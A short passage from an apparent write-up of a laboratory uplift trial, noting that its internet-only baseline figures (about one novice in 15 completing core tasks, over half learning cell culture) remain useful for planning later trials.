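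Some measurements from a null trial remain useful. In the laboratory trial, about one novice in 15 completed the core tasks with only the internet, and more than half learned cell culture. Those figures don't depend on any model, so they can help researchers plan the next trial.
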